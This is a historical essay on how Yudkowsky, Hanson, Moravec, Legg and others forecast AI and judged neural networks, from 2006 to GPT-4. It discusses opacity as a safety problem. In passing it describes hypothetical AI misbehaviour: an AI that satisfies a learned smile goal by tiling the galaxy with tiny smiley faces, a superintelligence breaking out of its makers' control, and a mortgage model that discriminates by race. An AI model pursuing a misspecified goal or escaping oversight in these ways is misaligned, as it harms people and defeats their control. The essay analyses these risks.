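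The next day Hanson put the question more generally. He called the most important and least modular features of a system its architecture, and the many small, separable ones its content. If progress came mostly from content, he argued, developers could share it and nobody would get far ahead. To race past the rest of the world, one project would need a series of powerful insights into architecture. Even twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times more effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough. In AI research he had seen endless rearrangements of a few old ideas, in systems "starved for content". He asked what evidence there was for so many insights, and why Yudkowsky didn't share his revolutionary clues, if he had any.

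Six years earlier, Yudkowsky would have agreed with part of this. He wrote then that intelligence was "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and warned against underestimating the detail.

Today's language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text rather than from a hand-typed store of facts like Cyc's, so Hanson was wrong to call learning from raw data a fantasy. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how machines would learn. But that text is the human heritage Hanson said machines would need to inherit, though nobody had to convert it into a shared format first. Neither man described the combination that worked, in which a general-purpose network with no explicit Bayes' rule learns from what people have already written.

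Hanson favoured a different scenario, in which people scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. He called these copies "ems", for emulations. Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain would work eventually, so they agreed that people could get human-level intelligence without a theory of it.

### Moravec and the speed of the brain

The first of the five proposals Yudkowsky attacked in December 2008 was to work out how fast the brain is and buy a computer to match. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making calculations of this kind since the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the time were already fast enough and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions,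 and found the machine hopelessly slow even for that.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, because researchers knew fairly well what it does. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. Based on the number of neurons, he assumed the whole brain would need about ten thousand times as much, or ten trillion operations a second. He then extended the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to a hundred trillion, reasoning that neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina. Computers were getting cheaper faster than he had expected, so he still predicted a date of about 2030, but now for a $1,000 computer.

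*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with an imaginary Moravec who announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in "2010 or thereabouts". A reader commented that Moravec had only predicted when cheap computers would be as fast as the brain, which was in the 2020s. Yudkowsky replied that this might be a 1998 version, which Moravec had updated after ten more years made the earlier prediction look less likely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading of Moravec. He quoted the sentence that seemed to be the source of the 2010 date, in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to reach the necessary speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Another commenter pointed to a section heading in Moravec's book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. But Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the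 book and found that the forty years referred to the power of a personal computer. The closest he found to a date for strong AI was a passage about robots that would work alongside people "in half a century" and reason far better than they did.

Moravec's own account is also evidence against the date of 2010, even for the 1988 book. By the mid-1980s he no longer hoped that anyone would buy AI researchers a supercomputer, and was asking when they could afford that speed themselves. In 2004 he mentioned that Virginia Tech had just linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that did more than ten trillion operations a second. He did not suggest that it would soon become intelligent, and noted that such machines were not available for robotics.

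Moravec's later predicted dates are all well after 2010 too. In the preface to his next book, posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he again projected humanlike competence in cheap computers in forty years. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

The more important disagreement was about whether hardware or ideas drive progress. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, Christiano tested this on chess. With modern software, the 1995 computer chess championship could have been won using about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. With modern hardware and the old software, winning would have cost far less than a thousandth as much, so by that measure hardware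 had mattered much more. But no realistic computer running 1995 software could have reached the standard of 2015, and by that measure ideas mattered more. The chess evidence therefore partly supported both Moravec's emphasis on hardware and Yudkowsky's emphasis on ideas.

### Legg's bet on 2028

Shane Legg, a computer scientist who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, was working among neuroscientists at University College London in 2009. He later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Every December he reviewed his predictions on his blog. In the 2009 review, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution, and was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

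He thought computing power was no longer the obstacle. A desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could already do about ten trillion operations a second, the figure Moravec had once given for the whole brain, and graphics cards were training deep belief networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. He lacked the right algorithms, and he expected to get them from two places.

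One was neuroscience. The brain seemed to learn from rewards by temporal difference learning, a method that computer scientists also used. The learner keeps predicting how much reward is coming and corrects each prediction using better information from the next moment. Leading experts told Legg that they would understand this system within ten years. The cortex was much harder, and he doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that neural networks and similar methods would do the cortex's job within ten years.

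Legg's use of the brain was better than the one Yudkowsky had attacked. He treated each finding about the brain as a hint about which designs could work, rather than assuming that a program would be intelligent because it had units like neurons. He wrote that the space left to search "contracts exponentially" as the hints pile up. That claim is too strong, because a hint helps only if the feature it describes matters, but Legg's approach does answer part of the objection about surface resemblance.

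Carl Shulman, who had taken part in the debate with Hanson, objected to the 90 per cent figure in a comment on the post. He thought most people who knew as much as Legg would give quite different dates, and named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT scientist with expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AI and the growth of computing together. Those he had asked roughly agreed with him, he said, but he admitted they were probably not a fair sample.

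AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives some idea of how unusual he was, even among people who worked on general AI. The median respondent at the 2009 conference gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person in conversation. Most respondents expected more from "integrative designs", which combine several methods, than from any single technique. This put them closer to Yudkowsky's 2002 paper than to anyone who hoped to scale up one kind of network.

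Legg did not assume the result would be pleasant. He ended a talk that October with a slide about the early 2020s called "the Halloween Scenario". In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, Wood (2009) thought it deserved a lot of attention.

At the end of 2011 he added that he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned rather than programmed in. His prediction was a few years too early. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm, came out in 2022.

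Legg has hardly changed his forecast since 2009. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His 2009 forecast now looks remarkably good, although the networks that support it depend more on scale and text than on discoveries about the brain.

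### Did the essays give a date?

Yudkowsky's essays against neural networks and connectionism contain no comparable forecast. The closest is a remark in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" about the seventeen years between the perceptron and backpropagation. He wrote that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed the step took between five minutes and three days. He concluded that people who put off the theory of Friendly AI because "AI is 30 years away" had "moldy jello in their skulls".

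One reader took this as a prediction and objected that it was sensible to doubt that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years. Another explained, correctly, that the thirty years referred to the theory of Friendly AI, which might well take that long to work out. If anything, the example suggests that AI dependent on new insights would arrive slowly, because even an obvious insight took seventeen years.

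The essays therefore questioned one route to AI without predicting when AI would arrive, which makes their accuracy harder to check than that of Legg's blog. Yudkowsky still rarely gave dates long afterwards. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the argument over his 2021 essay, notes that he doesn't offer many numbers. It finds one example, a bet in which he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

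## Was opacity already called dangerous before deep learning succeeded?

The essays of 2007 and 2008 were mostly about whether neural networks would ever become intelligent. Yudkowsky had already written about what might follow if they did. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), he called neural networks opaque and unfit for building a safe AI, a year before he started mocking them on Overcoming Bias. The paper contains much of the modern argument, though opacity played a smaller part in his thinking then than it does now.

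### The 2006 chapter

Yudkowsky wrote it as a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. When he announced the draft, he called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", his name for AI whose goals are good for people.

In a section about making progress on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky wrote that the field had techniques, including neural networks and evolutionary programming, that had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades". He called neural networks opaque because the user has no idea how a network makes its decisions, and said they could not easily be made transparent. Evolutionary programming mutates programs at random and keeps the ones that do best. He wrote that the resulting code does what its makers ask most of the time, in the circumstances they tested, but "may also do something else on the side".

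Opacity is a limit on what people know about a program, which is a separate problem from the program doing something else on the side. An opaque network might do exactly what its makers want, and somebody might catch a short evolved program misbehaving just by reading it. The worst case is a program that misbehaves and that nobody can read. In the modern argument, both complaints are about neural networks, whereas in 2006 Yudkowsky made the first about neural networks and the second about evolved programs.

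He wanted more precision than either technique offered because he planned an AI that would rewrite itself many times while keeping the same goal. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survived a hundred rewrites would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Code that worked most of the time would not be nearly reliable enough. But this argument applies only to an AI that rewrites itself, so someone who intended to prevent that could have accepted the argument and still used neural networks.

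Yudkowsky also worried about people who had no plan for safety. In his "nightmare scenario", mature, powerful, publicly available techniques combine to make a non-Friendly AI, and making a Friendly one would mean redoing thirty years of research. He compared this to the Y2K problem, an expensive repair made necessary because earlier programmers had not thought about the year 2000. Elsewhere in the chapter he argued that a superhuman AI able to rearrange matter would be "fatal for us" unless it took specific account of what happened to people. The chapter therefore already contains an argument that poorly understood techniques could lead to human extinction, although he did not set it out in one place.

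He explained how the nightmare could happen but gave no probability for it. He suggested that people ask how much understanding AI needs instead of how much hardware, a minimum that falls as computers get faster. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding. Faster computers make it easier to "combine poorly understood techniques that work", and he saw no obvious reason why they would help make the result safe. He imagined a promising prototype that attracts another $100 million, which buys a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make it nearly a thousand times as intelligent, but added that "mere doubt is not reliable" without a calculation.

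In 2006 Yudkowsky treated building AI without understanding it as a real danger. That was a more open view than his forecast two years later that an AI design would not work if he didn't know that it would. He repeated the warning even while mocking the idea. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a man who loved neural networks proposed building an AI without understanding how it worked, and Yudkowsky answered that even if the man managed to, he would not be able to predict a good outcome.

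That answer is sound, but not understanding an AI isn't enough to predict a bad outcome either. To argue that disaster was likely, Yudkowsky also had to claim that most of the goals an AI might end up with would be bad for people. He did believe this, but his reasons concerned human values and had little to do with whether anyone can understand how the AI works.

### The tanks in the trees

The chapter's best illustration of the danger is a story that Yudkowsky admitted might be apocryphal. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the other hundred perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days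 and the empty forest on sunny ones.

A network that was guessing would almost never get a hundred photographs right, so the test showed that it had learned something. Testing it on more photographs from the same days would only have made the researchers more confident. They needed pictures taken in different weather, or a way to look inside the network and see what it was responding to. Yudkowsky drew only the lesson about changed circumstances, but the story also shows why opacity matters, since the researchers could have spotted the mistake in a readable network.

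Yudkowsky told the story to criticise Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that this should become the source of their goals. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. While the AI was weak, it could meet its goal only by making people smile, so its makers would see nothing wrong. Once it had superhuman abilities, it could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

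In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning, he wrote, is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky made the same separation. He was right about the terms, but his 2001 proposal still based the AI's motives on what a machine had learned about happiness, and any learning method could learn the wrong thing if the examples allowed it.

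### How could a network be "more analyzable"?

In November 2008, Yudkowsky said that a neural network was "more analyzable" than the Socrates program. This is compatible with his calling neural networks opaque two years earlier, though the two remarks seem at odds.

He meant that a network does more of the work itself, so there is more in it to analyse. In 2006 he complained that this analysis was hard.

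Some neural networks are easy to interpret. In another early essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that a network with the right kind of units is mathematically identical to a simple Bayesian calculation. Suppose one word is four times as likely to appear in spam as in ordinary email, another is twice as likely, and the two appear independently. If spam and ordinary email are equally common, the odds that a message containing both words is spam are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9. A unit whose weights are the logarithms of 4 and 2 adds them, and its S-shaped output curve turns the sum into exactly 8/9. Each weight therefore measures the strength of one piece of evidence. Yudkowsky warned readers not to be too impressed by builders who proudly said they had no idea how their networks worked.

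The comparison with Socrates was a little unfair because that program is a toy, while real expert systems did useful work and their users could follow the steps. A toy was enough in 2008, when he was attacking the idea that logic is orderly and neural networks are mysterious. It is much less useful for judging whether an expert system with thousands of rules or a network with millions of weights would be easier to check for safety.

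### An old complaint among engineers

People who built safety-critical systems had already thought about that question, and most of them preferred the rules. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) collects their views. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote it to set out what he called a common view. When he announced the post, he said he wanted to find out which parts of that view were wrong or didn't apply well to AGI.

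The oldest warning Muehlhauser quoted is from Margaret Boden, who in 1977 compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice. She wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit", so that control would tend to stay in human hands. In 1996 Blay Whitby wrote that the safety problems of symbolic AI were "as nothing" compared with those of neural networks and genetic algorithms, which seemed inscrutable almost by definition. People could test such software on a number of cases but would not typically learn exactly how it worked. Another of Muehlhauser's sources, from 2009, explained that a neural network's very high accuracy did not reassure experts because nobody could prove that the network would perform well on every possible input.

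Engineers had called neural networks opaque, and said that this made them unsafe, before Yudkowsky did. They were thinking of damaged equipment, pollution and deaths caused by systems that each did one job. Yudkowsky's contribution was to make the same complaint about an AI that could improve itself and escape its makers' control.

The engineers also knew that they were giving up predictive accuracy, since neural networks usually predicted better than decision trees or rules. Muehlhauser cited a plot of four methods in which the most flexible ones tended to be the least transparent. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods, and in techniques for making opaque ones easier to interpret. Researchers could already extract rules from a trained network and analyse those, or look for the input that most strongly activated a particular unit, which gave some idea of what the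 unit had learned to detect. Muehlhauser called the rule-extraction methods "still fairly primitive", and he discussed deep learning in two sentences.

He also doubted that the labels meant much. A logical AI with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. A Bayesian network whose nodes match no human concept might be as hard to read as a large neural network. Even a complete computer copy of a human brain, if made today, would be mostly a black box. These examples suggest that size and unfamiliar concepts might make any capable system hard to read, not only a neural network.

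### The bank and the AGI

One of Muehlhauser's quotations came from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), which Yudkowsky wrote with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a Cambridge handbook. They imagined a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The algorithm isn't given anyone's race, but it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. Given ten applicants who seem equally qualified, it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

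If the bank used a complicated neural network, they wrote, it might be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" this was happening. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, would be much easier to inspect. An auditor might discover that it was using the addresses of applicants who were born or had lived in poor areas. The harms in this example, discrimination and the frustration of a rejected applicant who can't find out the reason, are serious but not fatal.

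The paper's next section makes a different argument, about AGI. The makers of a toaster can picture everything it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, because a program limited to moves they could think of would not have beaten the world champion. They could only be confident that its moves would tend towards winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that an AGI's makers would be in a similar position, but across thousands of situations that no one had foreseen. The makers couldn't check its behaviour in each one, so they would have to verify "what the system is trying to do". Inspecting its cognitive design might make that possible.

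Together, these two sections come very close to the modern premise. If safety depends on inspecting what an AGI is trying to do, and nobody can inspect a complicated neural network, then nobody can verify that an AGI made from one is safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not put it that way, and their section on AGI doesn't mention neural networks. They probably weren't picturing an AGI made from one.

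### How much depended on opacity?

A critic's summary from 2010 suggests that opacity was not yet central. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI himself, disputed the Institute's belief that an advanced AGI without a proof of safety would probably be a catastrophe. He complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this belief, so he put one together himself. In his version, an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve very quickly, and its goals would then probably not fit humans' complicated and fragile values. He left out opacity, and an AI whose makers understood every line of it could still fail in this way if they gave it the wrong goal.

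Yudkowsky gave more specific answers in a discussion three years later, and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has a transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, pointed out that nobody could understand exactly what was happening inside the perceptual systems people were building. He doubted that an AI with such a part would necessarily be dangerous. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting a vision system inside a Friendly AI if Google sold one that had learned to see much as a neural network does.

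Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" with that if people understood the learning algorithm relatively well and the system only formed beliefs and didn't decide what to do. He became nervous when a part of the system chose actions directly, and more so when it could also change the AI itself, because a mistake could then permanently alter the AI's purpose. He gave the example of a program that searches for mathematical proofs. If another program checks each proof, it doesn't matter how the search program found it, as long as the search program isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out.

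This was a sensible position, but it depended on an understood system around the opaque part. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about building a large AI out of such parts first and trying to make it safe afterwards. In today's language models, a single network both processes the question and determines the reply, so most of that understood system is missing.

Jacob Steinhardt, another researcher in the discussion, thought the dangerous designs might not work. He argued that a system that blindly repeated whatever had succeeded the last ten thousand times would be unsafe, but also bad at its job. "I want to believe that, but the problem is that human brains work," Yudkowsky replied. He argued that brains are also what worked the last ten million times, and that they go wrong when circumstances change. Steinhardt objected that people cope fairly well in new surroundings. They did not settle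 the question, which matters because if Steinhardt was right, an AI's makers would usually find its faults before it became powerful.

Muehlhauser told the same meeting that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with an architecture very different from one designed for safety. He was now guessing that something close to the nightmare of 2006 would happen. Yudkowsky still thought the machine learning of the day was "fine" at its present level of power, but he added that he would be much more worried if someone ran the same algorithms on a computer the size of the Moon.

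## When did the writers change their minds, and how wrong had they been?

The LessWrong reader who remembered Yudkowsky leaning towards symbolic AI also searched his published writing for when, how and why he came round to neural networks, but had a hard time finding out. Yudkowsky does not seem to have written an essay about it. The evidence is scattered through Facebook posts, transcripts and interviews between 2013 and 2023, and it points to several smaller changes of mind.

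### Image recognition and Go

In the autumn of 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. The network's guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks over the next few years.

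Yudkowsky's dated remarks closest in time to the contest come from an October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, though the participants did not discuss the contest. When Amodei asked about a vision system as good as the human cortex, Yudkowsky first asked whether it was "neuromorphic", meaning modelled on the brain. He found it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing. He said that if engineers got a machine to see the way people do, the method would be much more likely to work for other things too.

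In January 2016 he thought he was seeing something like this. DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go five games to nil. Computers had won at chess largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, but that works badly in Go, which has far more possible moves and positions that are hard to judge. AlphaGo combined a search with one neural network that suggested moves and another that evaluated positions.

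On 27 January Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that Deep Blue's victory at chess and robotic cars had not been signs that little time was left before AGI, but that the Go result was. He put it at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He was most alarmed by the implication that "Human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that existing algorithms were touching on its foundations. This was a bigger change than a new opinion of any one technique, because in 2002 he had blamed AI's failures on the hope of finding one simple process behind intelligence.

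He still did not say that neural networks would lead to AGI. In the post, he warned against concluding that deep learning, which means training networks with many layers, would be the final algorithm.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Thomas Kwa, a LessWrong reader, heard someone who had worked at MIRI say that Yudkowsky watched the match and was surprised. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo's games could look evenly matched to human players even though it won in the end. He later added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the essay. In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a reader wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

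MIRI partly changed its mind. In August 2016 it announced that it would begin work on an agenda called "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". According to a reply in the discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, the agenda assumed a fairly pessimistic case, in which AGI might come soon and its technology would not be "much more principled than modern-day deep learning systems".

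That October an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex described MIRI as basically assuming that AIs would be "entities of pure code and logic". Yudkowsky commented that MIRI had started putting significant effort into the case where AI grows out of current machine learning, such as neural networks. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI by then, said that the new agenda took about half its research time. He explained that MIRI used logic as a simplification, to set aside one gap in its understanding while it worked on another. He expected any new kinds of AI to look like a step forward from neural networks, "not a step backward to GOFAI".

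Soares's comment makes the reader's memory of Yudkowsky favouring symbolic AI harder to believe. The reader also recalled Yudkowsky saying that deep learning had shifted his opinion but was not the royal road to AGI, which fits the January post well. A later comment, apparently by the same person, dated the discussion to 2015 or 2016. Another reader asked for the post itself, and without it the only evidence for the remark is one person's memory.

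MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that by April 2017 the organization's senior staff had concluded that AGI was more likely to arrive soon than they had previously thought, partly because AI research had become more visibly exciting and better funded. MIRI had also accepted that AGI might grow out of something like deep learning, yet that year it cut back its machine-learning agenda, which was meant to prepare for that possibility. *2017 in review* (2018) still calls the agenda's problems "highly important" but less obviously tractable than MIRI's other research.

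In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had guessed during the Lee Sedol match that learning without human games might take a few months. AlphaGo Zero passed human level in three days, using one network instead of two.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that Hanson had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on parts from many companies. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the design and got a stronger player. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains", which he attributed to reality being further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

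That is a fair point against Hanson. But AlphaGo Zero also counted against Yudkowsky's early essays, since its makers could not have explained its moves step by step. Yudkowsky did not discuss this.

Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly from one simple tool is little evidence about how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. He thought the best evidence was the complexity of the strongest existing broad systems, such as the human brain. A commenter on Overcoming Bias instead argued that if people could cobble together superhuman programs in a garage from open code, no single company could control such programs. Yudkowsky had guessed that rivals could not simply copy AlphaGo Zero, because Google had special chips, DeepMind had rare expertise, or both.

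### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a network of 175 billion weights, trained to predict the next piece of a text. According to the transcript of a conversation in late 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky how far GPT-3 counted against his views. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Dario Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance. But he did not believe that anyone could scale the same design to 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> weights, about 1,700 times as many, train it on 10<sup>13</sup> samples and get human-level performance. He said he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI that went beyond "Stack More Layers".

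Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", though with great breadth. Ngo asked him to imagine later versions that could debate an economics professor and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky said a program could do that with arguments it had read on the internet, without any ability to do science. He did concede that he had slightly underestimated the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein. He had expected AI to cross it quickly, but AlphaGo and its successors had taken a couple of years to go from professional standard to beating everyone.

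Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind?" and said that his model of the future did not normally let him predict such things. This gives some support to the view that the early essays were never meant as forecasts, although Ngo was asking what AI would be able to do, not which kind of AI would do it.

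Early in 2023 Yudkowsky apparently still doubted that the current approach would scale to AGI, or so the alignment researcher Quintin Pope understood from a podcast interview he gave. Pope replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that he was more confident in the approach, because researchers had tried many others and this one gave the best results. He also pointed to the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, which its inventors had developed for language but which could learn to recognise images, navigate games and process audio with almost no changes.

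OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Yudkowsky discussed it later that month on episode 368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers would not get all the way to AGI, but added that "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

Yudkowsky was admitting only a mistake about how much transformers would gain from more layers, though people often cite this as his admission that he was wrong about neural networks. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, nine years after the essays on connectionism, and he didn't retract anything in those essays. He also didn't say that more layers would now be enough. In a TED talk that year, he guessed that AI would become smarter than humanity after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

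Yudkowsky has also admitted that in 2008 he misjudged how fast AI would progress. He has written that deep learning in the 2010s scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson".

As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems are all built on neural networks. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their makers also trained them by trial and error on many tasks, so their success does not show whether a much larger GPT-3 would have been enough by itself.

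### Were the essays forecasts?

Readers of LessWrong still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's early essays predicted that neural networks would fail. One critic tried to settle it by collecting Yudkowsky's comments and asking whether he was more likely to have written each one if he expected the networks to work or if he did not. He was much more likely to have written "I'm no fan of neurons" if he did not expect them to work.

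This method is good, but it can easily overstate the evidence. Suppose that each of five such comments is twice as likely to come from a doubter as from someone else. If the comments were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the writer was a doubter by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. They aren't independent, because a writer who enjoys making fun of an idea's supporters will do it repeatedly, whatever he thinks of the idea. The comments are still evidence that he expected little from neural networks, but they raise the odds by far less than a factor of 32.

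Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a person can hold a belief and still think most people who hold it do so for bad reasons. One pointed out that when the man in the 2008 essay praised neural networks for solving problems mysteriously, Yudkowsky objected to the mystery but did not deny the success. Another reader thought the passages about old ideas and marketing contained no claim that networks would fail within some period, "other than on the level of vibes".

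A third defence is that the neural networks of 2007 were different from those in AlphaGo. This reader argued that most of the difficulty in building AlphaGo lay in finding the right network design and buying computers fast enough to train it. Anyone who simply said "neural networks" in 2007 had solved neither problem. The outsiders' stock idea would have looked pretty good if it had been "we need faster computers".

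The critic answered that nobody, not even people who loved neural networks, expected AGI from experiments that had already failed, and that what mattered was whether the line of research had a future. The defender accepted this and agreed that the essays were evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in what would work, though not necessarily in what would be safe. That seems right, given how often he hinted in them that the networks would fail.

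Another critic worried that because Yudkowsky mostly gave qualitative judgments, his defenders could always find some sense in which he had been right. The critic compared this to the advice early in the Covid-19 pandemic that masks don't work. That advice was true in a sense, since cloth masks are poor and many people wear masks badly, but the critic thought people should judge it by its plain meaning.

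### Was it only the timing?

Gwern Branwen, a writer who was following neural networks in 2008, says Yudkowsky never denied that they could work. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky's main objection was that they were inscrutable black boxes, extremely hard to make safe enough to trust with great power, and Branwen thinks this is still true. He says Yudkowsky did get the timing wrong, as did Branwen himself and almost everyone else on LessWrong who had looked into the subject. Neural networks had seemed "a colossally long way away". Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher who tirelessly promoted his laboratory's work, had nothing better to show than a win in a handwritten-digit contest. Branwen makes an exception only for Legg, who he thinks still expected too much from neuroscience.

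Branwen is right about the mood of the time, and Yudkowsky had already raised the safety objection in the 2006 chapter. But in the essays that mocked neural networks, safety came second to the complaint that nobody had a good reason to expect intelligence from them.

A mistake about timing can also be a mistake about which approach will win. Suppose someone in 2008 expected designed AI to take forty years and neural networks eighty. If neural networks succeed in fifteen, this person was wrong only about the dates but still prepared for the wrong kind of AI. One reader, who had long favoured connectionism, made a similar complaint, writing that it did not help to say other approaches would have been safer "if no other paradigms ever had a chance".

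At some point between 2010 and 2014, two claims about gradient descent had persuaded this reader: that with a few simple tricks it approximates Bayesian inference reasonably well, and that it does not get badly stuck when a network has more weights than it needs. If the first is true, gradient descent, which Yudkowsky distrusted, is a rough version of the Bayesian inference he admired. Branwen came to expect more from neural networks by reading the research closely and collecting examples of larger networks working better.

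### Could he have kept quiet on purpose?

Some defenders suggest that if Yudkowsky had expected neural networks to succeed, he would not have said so. He thought they were unsafe, and a public prediction might have encouraged people to build them.

The critic who had collected his comments replied that a person with this worry should say nothing about neural networks, because mocking them while secretly expecting them to work would be dishonest and would draw attention to them anyway. He could also have published a hash of his prediction. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and nobody can practically recover the text from it. The author can reveal the text years later, and anyone can check that it produces the same string.

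The critic added that if a correct sealed prediction would have raised people's trust in Yudkowsky, its absence should lower it. Suppose you trust a forecaster at 50 on a scale of 100, think there is a 10 per cent chance of a correct sealed prediction, and would raise your trust to 80 if one appeared. Your average trust after looking has to equal your trust before, so finding nothing should lower it only slightly, to about 47. The defender preferred a scoring rule that takes points only from people who predict wrongly, so silent people would lose nothing.

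Yudkowsky did hold back some of his ideas. He told Ngo that anyone with a correct theory of how to make AGI more capable would do the world a disservice by sharing it. But the ideas he was withholding in 2021 were about routes to AGI other than adding more layers. He also lost money betting against AlphaGo, which a secret believer in neural networks would be unlikely to do.

### The hot-air balloon

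In one of the early essays, Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of aerodynamic lift. A reader answered with the Montgolfier brothers, who in 1783 built the first balloon to carry people. They had seen fabric float above a fire and thought that the smoke lifted it. Hot air was lifting it, but their balloon flew despite their mistake.

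The reader also pointed out that birds were never the only example of flight. People had watched insects, leaves, arrows and clouds, and an inventor could look for what these had in common, build something and try again, and might come to understand flight through the attempts. Yudkowsky may have meant only that someone with a single example and no insight will fail, but the reader thought this too uninteresting to be his point.

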